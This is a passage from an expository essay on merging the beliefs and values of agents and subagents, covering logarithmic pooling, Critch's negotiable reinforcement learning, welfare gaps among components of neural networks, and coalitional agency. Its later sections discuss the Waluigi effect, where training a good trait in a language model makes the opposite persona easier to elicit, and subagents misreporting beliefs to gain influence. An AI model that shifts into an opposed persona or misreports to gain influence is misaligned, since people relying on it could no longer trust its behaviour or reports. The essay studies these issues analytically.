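Both gentlemen want to fight because each expects to win. Averaging their values gives 0.5 if gentleman 1 wins and −2 if gentleman 2 wins. Whether their beliefs are averaged or multiplied, each has about an even chance of winning, so the pair as a whole refuses the duel even though both members want it.

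They then learn that gentleman 2 doesn't have a better weapon. Gentleman 1 raises his estimate of his own chance of winning to 0.94, and gentleman 2 now thinks they are evenly matched. Both still want to fight. If the pair averages these new beliefs, it gives gentleman 1 a 0.72 chance of winning, values the duel at −0.19 and refuses. But conditioning the pair's earlier average on the news gives gentleman 1 a chance of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, which makes the duel worth 0.08. So a pair that averages would plan to fight if gentleman 2 had no better weapon, then refuse on learning that he had none.

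The logarithmic pool gives gentleman 1 a 0.80 chance of winning whether the pair merges its beliefs before or after the news. The duel is then worth 0.01, so the pair narrowly agrees to fight, as it would have planned to do before the news.

### Averaging values and multiplying beliefs

Dietrich proves that a group must merge beliefs and values in this way if it meets four conditions:

- It always maximizes the expected value of some utility function.
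- When everyone learns the same fact, its new preferences are its old ones conditional on that fact.
- If its members have exactly the same beliefs and are all indifferent between two options, so is the group.
- Its preferences depend continuously on those of its members.

With at least three possibilities and fixed individual values, a group meets these conditions if and only if

$$U(o) = \sum_i v_i\, U_i(o) + c, \qquad P(s) \propto \prod_i P_i(s)^{w_i}.$$

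Here $U_i(o)$ is the utility of outcome *o* to member *i*, and *c* is a constant. The second formula is the logarithmic pool.

The weighted-sum formula for values comes from Harsanyi's theorem, which applies whenever the members have the same beliefs. Dietrich shows that the updating condition stops the group's values from changing with its members' beliefs, so the same formula must hold when those beliefs differ.

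The formula for beliefs comes from comparing possibilities two at a time. Suppose everyone learns that either *s* or *t* is true. Conditioning doesn't change the ratio between the group's probabilities for *s* and *t*, and the only thing left for that ratio to depend on is the members' own ratios for *s* and *t*. Let *f* be the function that turns their ratios into the group's. With a third possibility *u*, the ratio of *s* to *u* is the ratio of *s* to *t* times the ratio of *t* to *u*. So *f* must satisfy

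$$f(x_1 y_1, \dots, x_n y_n) = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)\, f(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

The only continuous functions that do this are products of powers, $x_1^{w_1} \cdots x_n^{w_n}$. The exponents must sum to one because the group must keep any belief that all its members share.

As in the Acme case, a linear pool with learning weights avoids this conclusion because it reweights each gentleman by the probability he gave the news. Gentleman 1 gave it 0.9 and gentleman 2 gave it 0.3, so equal belief weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The pair then gives gentleman 1 the required 0.83 chance of winning and values the duel at 0.08.

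Dietrich's weights on beliefs are separate from his weights on values. For example, a composite could rely heavily on one component's knowledge of medicine and still count every component's interests equally. The third condition is weak enough to allow negative value weights, under which the group would try to frustrate a member's preferences. A stronger condition rules this out by requiring the group to follow shared preferences as well as shared indifference, but only when beliefs are identical.

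### Priorities that follow predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the Pareto condition and gives up the single set of beliefs. He considers two principals (people, companies or states) with different values and beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. They choose the machine's policy before it observes anything.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that policy.

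A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't follow it. If Alice's weight is *r*, giving her the whole cake is worth 30*r*, giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it is worth 20. So whatever colour the robot sees, it splits the cake if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Bob if *r* is lower, and gives it all to Alice if *r* is higher. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, but one person still never gets more than half.

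A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, allow the machine to choose between policies at random, which makes the set of achievable pairs of expected utilities convex. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes

$$w_1\, \mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2\, \mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$$

for some nonnegative weights, where $\mathbb{E}_j$ is the expectation according to principal *j*'s own beliefs.

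This sum is also the expected utility of an imaginary single agent. The agent doesn't know which of two stories is true. In one, the world works as principal 1 thinks and principal 1's values are the right ones to pursue. In the other, both are as principal 2 has them. The agent updates its belief about which story is true by Bayes' theorem. After observations $o_1, \dots, o_i$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}$, which together form the history $h_i$, it should therefore choose the action *a* that maximizes

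$$\sum_j w_j\, P_j(o_1, \dots, o_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\; \mathbb{E}_j[U_j \mid h_i, a].$$

The expectation assumes that the machine follows the same rule at every later step, so one can calculate the policy backwards from the last decision. The probabilities treat the earlier actions as given.

The robot thus multiplies each principal's priority by the probability that principal gave to what the robot has seen. Learning weights and the wealth of Kelly bettors change in the same way, but here the change also affects how much each principal's interests count. If the robot starts with equal priorities and sees red, Alice's priority becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving her the cake is then worth 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. A milder disagreement might not affect the outcome. If Alice had been 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the priorities would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and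 the robot would have split the cake. If the principals have the same beliefs, their priorities never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

With equal priorities, fighting the duel has a value of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.85, or about 0.48, so the machine has them fight. Learning that there is no better weapon multiplies the priorities by 0.9 and 0.3. After rescaling they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the duel is worth about 0.63.

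The opposite news would multiply the priorities by 0.1 and 0.7, reducing gentleman 1's share to 1/8. The duel would then be worth 1/8 × (−5) + 7/8 × 1 = 0.25, so the machine would make him fight a duel he was sure to lose. He accepted this policy because he thought such news unlikely. If he had bargained for a starting priority above 7/12, the machine would have them fight only if there was no better weapon. The theorem doesn't determine the starting priorities, and Critch points out that ignoring one principal completely is also Pareto-optimal.

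Desai, Critch and Russell built a small machine of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). It moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants it to reach one goal and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach a different goal and believes that 20% of moves slip in an unintended direction.

In one run, moves always succeeded. The machine set off towards principal 2's goal, but each successful move raised the odds in principal 1's favour by a factor of 1/0.8. After eight moves the odds were about six times their starting value, and the machine turned towards principal 1's goal. In another run, on slippery ice, the first move slipped. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its priority fell to zero and the machine went to principal 2's goal. A linear pool with learning weights also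 stops giving weight to the beliefs of a component that makes such a mistake, but here the component's interests stop counting as well.

Desai and colleagues worried that the losing side might want to end the cooperation, so they estimated how much reward the loser would still expect, by its own beliefs, at each step. On solid ice, principal 2 stayed hopeful until the machine turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. On slippery ice, principal 1's expectations collapsed after the first move. Both sides find the bet attractive in advance, but one will usually regret it, so the machine needs a way to hold them to the agreement.

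### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Dietrich's group can override its members even when they all agree. Mongin defends doing so when conflicting reasons make their agreement spurious. In his example, a bridge could connect a poor country to a rich neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away their traditional way of life. Others value that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience without threatening their traditions. Mongin argues that an organization deciding whether to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build it, since preferences matter only because of the reasons behind them, and these reasons conflict. He adds that spurious agreement isn't a reason to oppose the bridge either.

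Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that people who trade because their tastes differ can both be right, since tastes can't be mistaken, but if they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken.

The cake bet shows that an apparent gain can come entirely from a mistake. If the probability of red is *q*, Alice's expected utility from the bet is 30*q* and Bob's is 30(1 − *q*). These always sum to 30, so they can't both be right to expect 27. Splitting the cake gives them 40 in total, so if we can compare their utilities, the bet leaves them with 10 less in total whatever the colour.

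Critch replies that principals who refuse such bets "leave Pareto improvements on the table" while they are bargaining over the policy. This matters most when they can refuse to cooperate. Critch and Russell consider two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system or race to build one each. Each nation will judge the shared system by its own beliefs, so a policy that overrides those beliefs could make racing look better to both, even if an outsider judges their optimism to be inconsistent.

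The reply is much weaker when the components are parts of one mind and can't leave it. If the composite aims to benefit its components rather than win their consent, it has no reason to offer them a bet that lowers the total whatever happens. Critch also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Components with different evidence would want to share it before betting. Critch lists trading information as an unsolved problem for his approach.

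### Which agreements count

The duel isn't as clear a case of spurious agreement as the cake bet. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* proposes to respect a shared preference only if some single belief could justify it for everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice prefers the bet only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. With Dietrich's numbers, the duel passes. If gentleman 1 had a 90% chance of winning, the duel would be worth 0.4 to him and 0.1 to gentleman 2, so both could reasonably want it. Dietrich's group refuses at first only because it thinks gentleman 1 is far too optimistic.

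Other proposals respect unanimity under different conditions. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a condition from earlier work by Danan and others, under which unanimity is respected when the members have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respect it when the members agree on the probabilities of all the events that the options depend on. Dietrich requires them to agree on every probability. The table shows how these conditions apply to the duel before the news, the cake bet and the one-winner ticket that the Acme board considered. Both Acme blocs cared only about money and gave the ticket a 5/9 chance of paying, but for conflicting reasons.

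| When the group must follow a unanimous preference | Duel | Cake bet | One-winner ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If one shared belief could justify it for everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| If members have the same tastes | No | No | Yes |
| If members agree on the probabilities of the relevant events | No | No | Yes |
| If members have exactly the same beliefs | No | No | No |

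Only the last condition lets the board turn down the ticket, as the logarithmic pool does. The two conditions above it both lead to linear pools of beliefs when each member has a single set of probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* also reaches linear pooling, by counting unanimity only under beliefs that society considers reasonable. Excluding spurious agreement therefore isn't enough alone to justify the logarithmic pool. Dietrich gets the logarithmic pool because he also requires Bayesian updating without a memory. He conjectures that combining this requirement with the condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would force the group to give one member's beliefs all the weight.

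A probability that everyone shares can still be a poor guide. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then gives a probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people draw one. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each gives "even" a probability of 0.1. Someone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. Both people would favor an option that pays only if the number is odd, but they would drop it after talking.

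*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to the condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which can require a group to contradict what all its members would prefer if they pooled their private information. Anyone who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the condition can already work out that information by looking at which possibilities each member gives zero probability. This suggests that a composite should combine its subagents' evidence first and then check whether they agree unanimously.

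Spurious agreements are also hard to identify in practice. Dietrich notes that preferences alone don't reveal an agent's beliefs unless its values are the same in every state of the world. A gentleman who is eager to duel may think he will probably win, or he may especially enjoy winning in the circumstances where he would win. A composite that sees only its components' choices can't tell which explanation is correct.

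### A policy without beliefs of its own

Critch's robot has the same ambiguity. An observer could explain all its choices by supposing that it considers red and green equally likely and values giving Alice the whole cake at 27 if the cake is red and 3 if it is green, with these values reversed for Bob. Another could suppose that it is 90% sure the cake is red and choose different values to fit. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour, so both explanations give the robot values that neither of its owners has.

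The imaginary agent behind the policy still has a forecast of what the machine will observe next, and this forecast is a linear pool with learning weights. After the news about the weapon, it gives gentleman 1 a 0.83 chance of winning, the same as the linear pair that updates correctly. But the linear pair applies that probability to the averaged values and gets 0.08, while the imaginary agent pairs each gentleman's values with his own beliefs and gets 0.63. Replacing the machine's beliefs with better forecasts, without changing anything else, would break the agreement that the policy implements.

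Critch acknowledges that the imaginary agent mixes "is" and "ought", which many people would call a category mistake. Seeing a red cake doesn't make Alice more deserving. But he suggests that a person who is roughly such a composite might experience the shift in priorities as discovering the answer to a moral question. If so, the feeling would be a poor guide to what is right, since it would reflect only which part of the person had predicted events well.

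Linking influence to predictions also gives subagents a reason to misreport their beliefs, a problem Critch leaves open. Suppose Bob is 85% sure the cake is red, Alice is 45% sure, and the robot starts with equal priorities. If both report honestly and the cake is red, Bob's priority becomes 0.85/1.30, or about 0.65, and the robot splits the cake. If the cake is green, Alice gets it all. Bob's expected utility is therefore 0.85 × 20 = 17. If he instead claims to be 95% sure, his priority after red rises to about 0.68, just over the 2/3 he needs to get the whole cake. By their real beliefs, his expected utility rises to 25.5, while Alice's falls from 25.5 to 16.5. A composite that links influence to predictions can therefore end up with exaggerated beliefs as well as a biased division of the cake.

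## Whether the components gain from being merged

Critch's principals judge a merger by how well they expect it to serve their values. But the parts of a single mind may not have values separate from their beliefs. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give each component a single probability distribution over outcomes, representing both what it predicts and what it favours. They then ask when every component does better inside a composite than alone.

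The idea comes from active inference, a theory in neuroscience that treats an agent's goals as predictions it acts to make true. A component that likes cats, for example, gives a high probability to petting one, and it acts by drawing an outcome from its distribution. Lee and colleagues set the value of outcome *s* to component *i* at $\log P_i(s)$, so a component places more value on outcomes to which it gives a higher probability.

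This leads to the logarithmic pool through a calculation that language models already perform. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a number called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and rescaling the results. If the composite's logit for *s* is the weighted sum of its components' values, then before rescaling softmax gives

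$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_i w_i \log P_i(s)\Bigr) = \prod_i P_i(s)^{w_i}.$$

Dietrich's theorem also adds up values and multiplies beliefs, but here a single sum does both jobs.

### The welfare gap

To see whether a component gains, Lee and colleagues compare the value it would get on average if outcomes followed the composite's distribution *P* with what it would get if they followed its own. They call the difference the welfare gap:

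$$\Delta_i = \sum_s P(s) \log P_i(s) - \sum_s P_i(s) \log P_i(s).$$

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and two components agree on the first but have opposite preferences between the other two. With equal weights, their gains in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) are as follows.

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Gain for each component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | |
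| Component 2 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| Linear pool | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.017 |

The three outcomes are worth −0.105, −2.66 and −3.51 to component 1. Their average value to it is −0.386 under its own distribution, −0.381 under the logarithmic pool and −0.403 under the linear pool. Both pools give the last two outcomes equal probability, which lowers component 1's average because it prefers the second to the third. The logarithmic pool more than makes up for this by raising the probability of the outcome both components like best, but the linear pool leaves that probability at 0.90.

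The gain is larger when each component gives almost no probability to the other's second most likely outcome. If the components' distributions are (0.899, 0.100, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.100), the logarithmic pool gives the first outcome probability 0.978, and each component gains about 0.13. Lee and colleagues use distributions of this shape to prove that any number of components can all strictly gain when there are three or more outcomes.

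### Why the linear pool can't benefit everyone

Components that differ can never all gain under the linear pool. The proof starts by rewriting the welfare gap as

$$\Delta_i = H(P_i) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_i).$$

Here $H(P) = -\sum_s P(s)\log P(s)$ is the entropy of a distribution, which measures how spread out it is. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{P_i(s)}$, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The weighted average of the gaps is therefore

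$$\sum_i w_i \Delta_i = \Bigl[\sum_i w_i H(P_i) - H(P)\Bigr] - \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_i).$$

Entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies. Under the linear pool, *P* is such a mixture, so the bracket is negative. Subtracting the divergences lowers the total further. Since the average gap is negative, at least one component loses. In the example, the bracket and the divergences each account for about half of the loss of 0.017.

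Lee and colleagues explain the result by comparing the linear pool to a random dictatorship. Each sample from the pool comes from one component, so the others may do badly.

With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool can't benefit everyone either. If component *i* gives the first outcome a probability of $x_i$ and the pool gives it *x*, the gap simplifies to

$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i)\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

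A component that favours the first outcome thus gains only if the pool gives that outcome a higher probability than the component does. But the pool always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities it merges, so the component that most favours the first outcome must lose or, if none favours it, the one that most favours the second. For example, components that give the first outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 have a logarithmic pool of 0.79. The component at 0.6 gains 0.08, and the one at 0.9 loses 0.25. Components at 0.8 and 0.4, which favour different outcomes, both lose.

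More outcomes don't guarantee a mutual gain. Lee and colleagues prove that under the logarithmic pool, some sets of components have no choice of positive weights that makes every component better off. A shorter argument covers every pooling rule. Suppose each of three components gives a different outcome probability 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Whether a component gains then depends only on the probability the composite gives to that component's most likely outcome, which must exceed 0.8. At most one component can therefore gain, whatever the weights or pooling rule.

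### What the measure rewards

The entropy formula shows that a component can gain only if the composite is less spread out than the component. The best composite for any component always produces that component's favourite outcome. In the table's example, both components would gain 0.28 if the composite always produced the first outcome, compared with 0.006 from the logarithmic pool.

This makes some sense if the distributions represent goals. Someone who mostly wants to hike may be glad to live with a partner who makes hiking even more likely. But it is then unclear why the component, acting alone, would draw outcomes from its distribution instead of always choosing its favourite. One standard explanation is that it values variety too. The distribution *Q* that maximizes

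$$\sum_s Q(s)\log P_i(s) + H(Q)$$

is $P_i$ itself, so a component that cares about entropy in this way has a reason to behave as Lee and colleagues assume. However, if the welfare gap also counts the entropy, it becomes $-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i)$, which is never positive. No component would then gain from any merger. The mutual gains therefore depend on judging components by a standard that doesn't explain how they act on their own.

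The welfare gap is even less suitable if the distributions represent beliefs. A component with beliefs has to judge the composite's forecasts by its own probabilities. Using the logarithmic score, it expects the composite to get

$$\sum_s P_i(s)\log P(s),$$

which is highest when *P* is $P_i$. So no component expects any pool to forecast better than it does. In the example, component 1 expects to score −0.386 itself, and expects −0.394 from the linear pool and −0.395 from the logarithmic pool. The linear pool comes out slightly ahead, as it must on average by this score.

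The theorem against the linear pool therefore doesn't count against averaging beliefs. It applies to components that want the composite to produce particular outcomes, and a component that only forecasts doesn't want this. Lee and colleagues defend their choice of values by pointing out that training pushes language models to maximize the log probability of text. But that training rewards a model for giving a high probability to text that people wrote, not for making probable text come about, so it gives little reason to think that the model's parts want whatever they predict.

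### Splitting a component

If agents consist of subagents, one would like to identify a composite's components. The logarithmic pool makes it easy to find a set of components, but the set is not unique. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct components, with almost any weights. One can choose all the components but one freely, then solve for the last.

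Suppose a composite gives three outcomes probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). An analyst could assign half of its weight to a component that puts nearly all its probability on the third outcome, with (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The second component must then be proportional to the square of the composite's probabilities divided by the first component's, which comes to about (0.734, 0.264, 0.001). The geometric average of these two components, once rescaled, is the composite. But two components with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and about (0.77, 0.18, 0.05) produce the same composite, and neither puts nearly all its probability on one outcome. A related theorem shows that one can fix several components in advance and still find others that complete the pool.

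A component can also be split. If component 1 is itself a logarithmic pool of smaller parts, the composite can pool those parts directly, as long as their weights keep the same proportions and add up to component 1's weight. The composite's distribution stays the same because the exponents multiply. This is useful for a theory meant to apply at every scale, since describing a company as a group of departments or as a group of people gives the same result.

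The gains don't carry over in the same way. Component 1 in the table, with (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), is the equal-weight logarithmic pool of two parts:

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Gain from the composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| First part | 0.950 | 0.018 | 0.032 | −0.16 |
| Second part | 0.744 | 0.231 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

The composite is good for component 1 but bad for its first part, which dislikes the second outcome much more than component 1 does. Lee and colleagues prove that such a split always exists for a group in which everyone gains. They compare it to a person whose goals fit a group's but whose desire to sleep conflicts with the group's productivity. Exact copies of a component gain as much as the original, but a composite can't satisfy everyone by splitting itself into slightly altered copies. To a first approximation,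 the weighted gains and losses of such copies cancel, so the copies can't all gain except in special cases where the first-order effects vanish. Whether every component gains therefore depends on how the composite is divided into components.

### Subagents in a trained network

This freedom makes it hard to infer from a network's outputs that it contains a particular subagent. The composite in the last example behaves the same whether or not one of its components heavily favors the third outcome. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline, not a claim about the mechanism of any particular model. A decomposition in their sense need not correspond to an identifiable circuit or persona inside the network, and they use words like "persona" as informal names for parts of the probability model.

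Lee and colleagues' main application is the Waluigi effect, named after a villain in Nintendo's games. This is the observation that training a language model to have a good trait can make it easier to elicit the opposite trait. They consider a composite that gives more weight to a helpful component, "Luigi", while its overall distribution stays almost the same. They prove that if no component similar to Luigi loses weight, a component opposed to Luigi must gain some.

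The proof is sound, but the conclusion follows largely from requiring the whole to stay nearly constant. If a similar component can lose weight instead, no opposed component has to gain any. And since one can choose most of the components freely, a decomposition that contains a "Waluigi" doesn't show that the network contains one. The same caution applies to the paper's theorem that bringing out the bad component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. The theorem compares the first-order effects of equally small changes within the probability model, and it hasn't been tested as a training method.

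The network's structure can remove some of the freedom. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has identifiable parts whose contributions can be measured. In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor calculate welfare gaps for such parts in three trained models (Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B). They look at single parts, random groupings and groupings found by a search algorithm, and count a grouping as feasible if no group in it loses. The gaps stay stable when recomputed on held-out data, but whether they carry over to a different body of text depends on the model and on how finely it is divided. They present this as a test of whether the gap measures anything real, independent of whether the parts are subagents.

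Even with the parts fixed, a component's gain depends on how its contribution is scaled. A network adds its parts' contributions to the logits, so if softmax is applied to each contribution separately, the network's output is proportional to the product of the resulting distributions. To describe the same output as a logarithmic pool of *n* parts with equal weights, each contribution must first be multiplied by *n*, which makes every part's distribution sharper. In the table's example, component 1's distribution is (0.684, 0.191, 0.125) without this scaling and (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) with it. Its gain is 0.32 in the first case and 0.006 in the second, although the network is the same.

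The theorem about two outcomes also requires the exponents to sum to one. If two parts each give an outcome probability 0.8, their plain product, with both exponents equal to one, gives it 0.94, and both parts gain about 0.20. So a network that adds logits does multiply distributions, but the impossibility results apply to it only if its exponents sum to one, which adding logits doesn't guarantee.

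### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo has also proposed a broader, less formal theory called coalitional agency. It describes an agent as a set of subagents that cooperate and compete, each made of smaller subagents. Unlike the distributions in the theorems, these subagents can act strategically, so a rule that averages their predictions, weighted by confidence, may reward them for adjusting their reports to what they expect the others to report. Ngo therefore looks for procedures that make honesty each subagent's best policy, and suggests a different one for each part of decision-making.

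- For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market like the one in logical induction.
- For actions, he proposes an auction for the right to carry out a plan. A trader can profit from predicting any one step of a plan, but achieving the plan requires control over all its steps.
- For values, he proposes a vote, because nothing ever happens that would settle a bet about which values are right. One method he discusses picks a subagent at random, in proportion to its share of the vote, and follows its first choice.

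The random vote looks like the random dictatorship that Lee and colleagues reject, but the chosen subagent names its favourite outcome, whereas the linear pool draws an outcome from that subagent's distribution. The two components in the table would both name the first outcome, so each would gain 0.28. The vote still couldn't satisfy all three components if each gave a different outcome a probability of 0.8.

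Whether the market produces a logarithmic pool depends on the traders' attitudes to risk, so coalitional agency doesn't support multiplying beliefs in every case. This is consistent with the theorems, because the market merges only beliefs and leaves goals to the vote.

Ngo conjectures that agents who maximize expected utility would often settle on a system like this one if they could bargain over how to make decisions together. He cites Critch's result that such agents should bet their influence on their predictions. One could then call the market's prices the composite's beliefs and the vote's outcome its goals. Critch's result supports only part of the conjecture, because Ngo's system settles values by a separate vote that doesn't depend on predictions.

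### Objections to the coalitional view

Ngo's early post *Coalitional agency* assumes that subagents have situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what they are and what situation they are in. Ngo concedes that this is speculative, since people still debate whether whole AI systems have it, but argues that conflicts within a person are hard to describe without attributing some awareness to the person's parts, and that similar dynamics may occur in other agents. The assumption matters for the choice of rule because, if a network's components are only factors in a product, they can't lie about their beliefs, and the composite doesn't need a market to keep them honest.

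One critic objects that some capable agents have no subagents. A basic chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. The division into subagents also has to stop somewhere, or a rock could count as a coalition of cooperating molecules. Ngo replies that it ends with subagents whose tasks, such as picking up a cup, are so simple that they involve little planning. He is willing to describe these as maximizing a narrow utility function. This answers the worry about endless division, but it concedes that an agent need not be a coalition, so the theory can only apply to sophisticated agents.

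The same critic argues that even where subagents exist, a well-functioning coalition will look like a single agent from outside. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialized organisms, but it behaves so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. Natural selection, or training, should turn subagents into parts that serve the whole. Ngo agrees that coalitions and single agents become alike as they approach perfect planning, but he expects even AI systems well beyond human ability to fall short of that. He thinks an imperfect planner benefits from parts that use different concepts. For example, one subagent might devise a clever plan, and another that can't follow the reasoning might still warn that similar plans usually fail.

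This is the best argument for the coalitional view, but it supports keeping several models more clearly than it supports subagents with their own aims. The critic suspects that a good design could store incompatible models without making them compete, and points out that the best game-playing systems aren't collections of separate agents. Another participant in the discussion similarly argues that a single agent could choose which other agents or computations to consult, and so get the benefits of a coalition without being built as one. Ngo compares this argument to saying that economists don't need the idea of a company because individuals could sign separate contracts. His comparison shows that a coalition can be a useful unit of description, but not that every advanced agent must be one.

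Merging also has a practical drawback. A comment in the discussion *Scott Garrabrant rejects the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives axiom* cites Robin Hanson's account of organizations that decay as the boundaries between their departments break down, and warns that coalitional agency risks the same decay by letting many subagents weigh in on every decision. Markets and auctions reduce this problem if subagents can stay out of questions they know nothing about, but a vote on values doesn't, because every subagent with preferences has a reason to take part.
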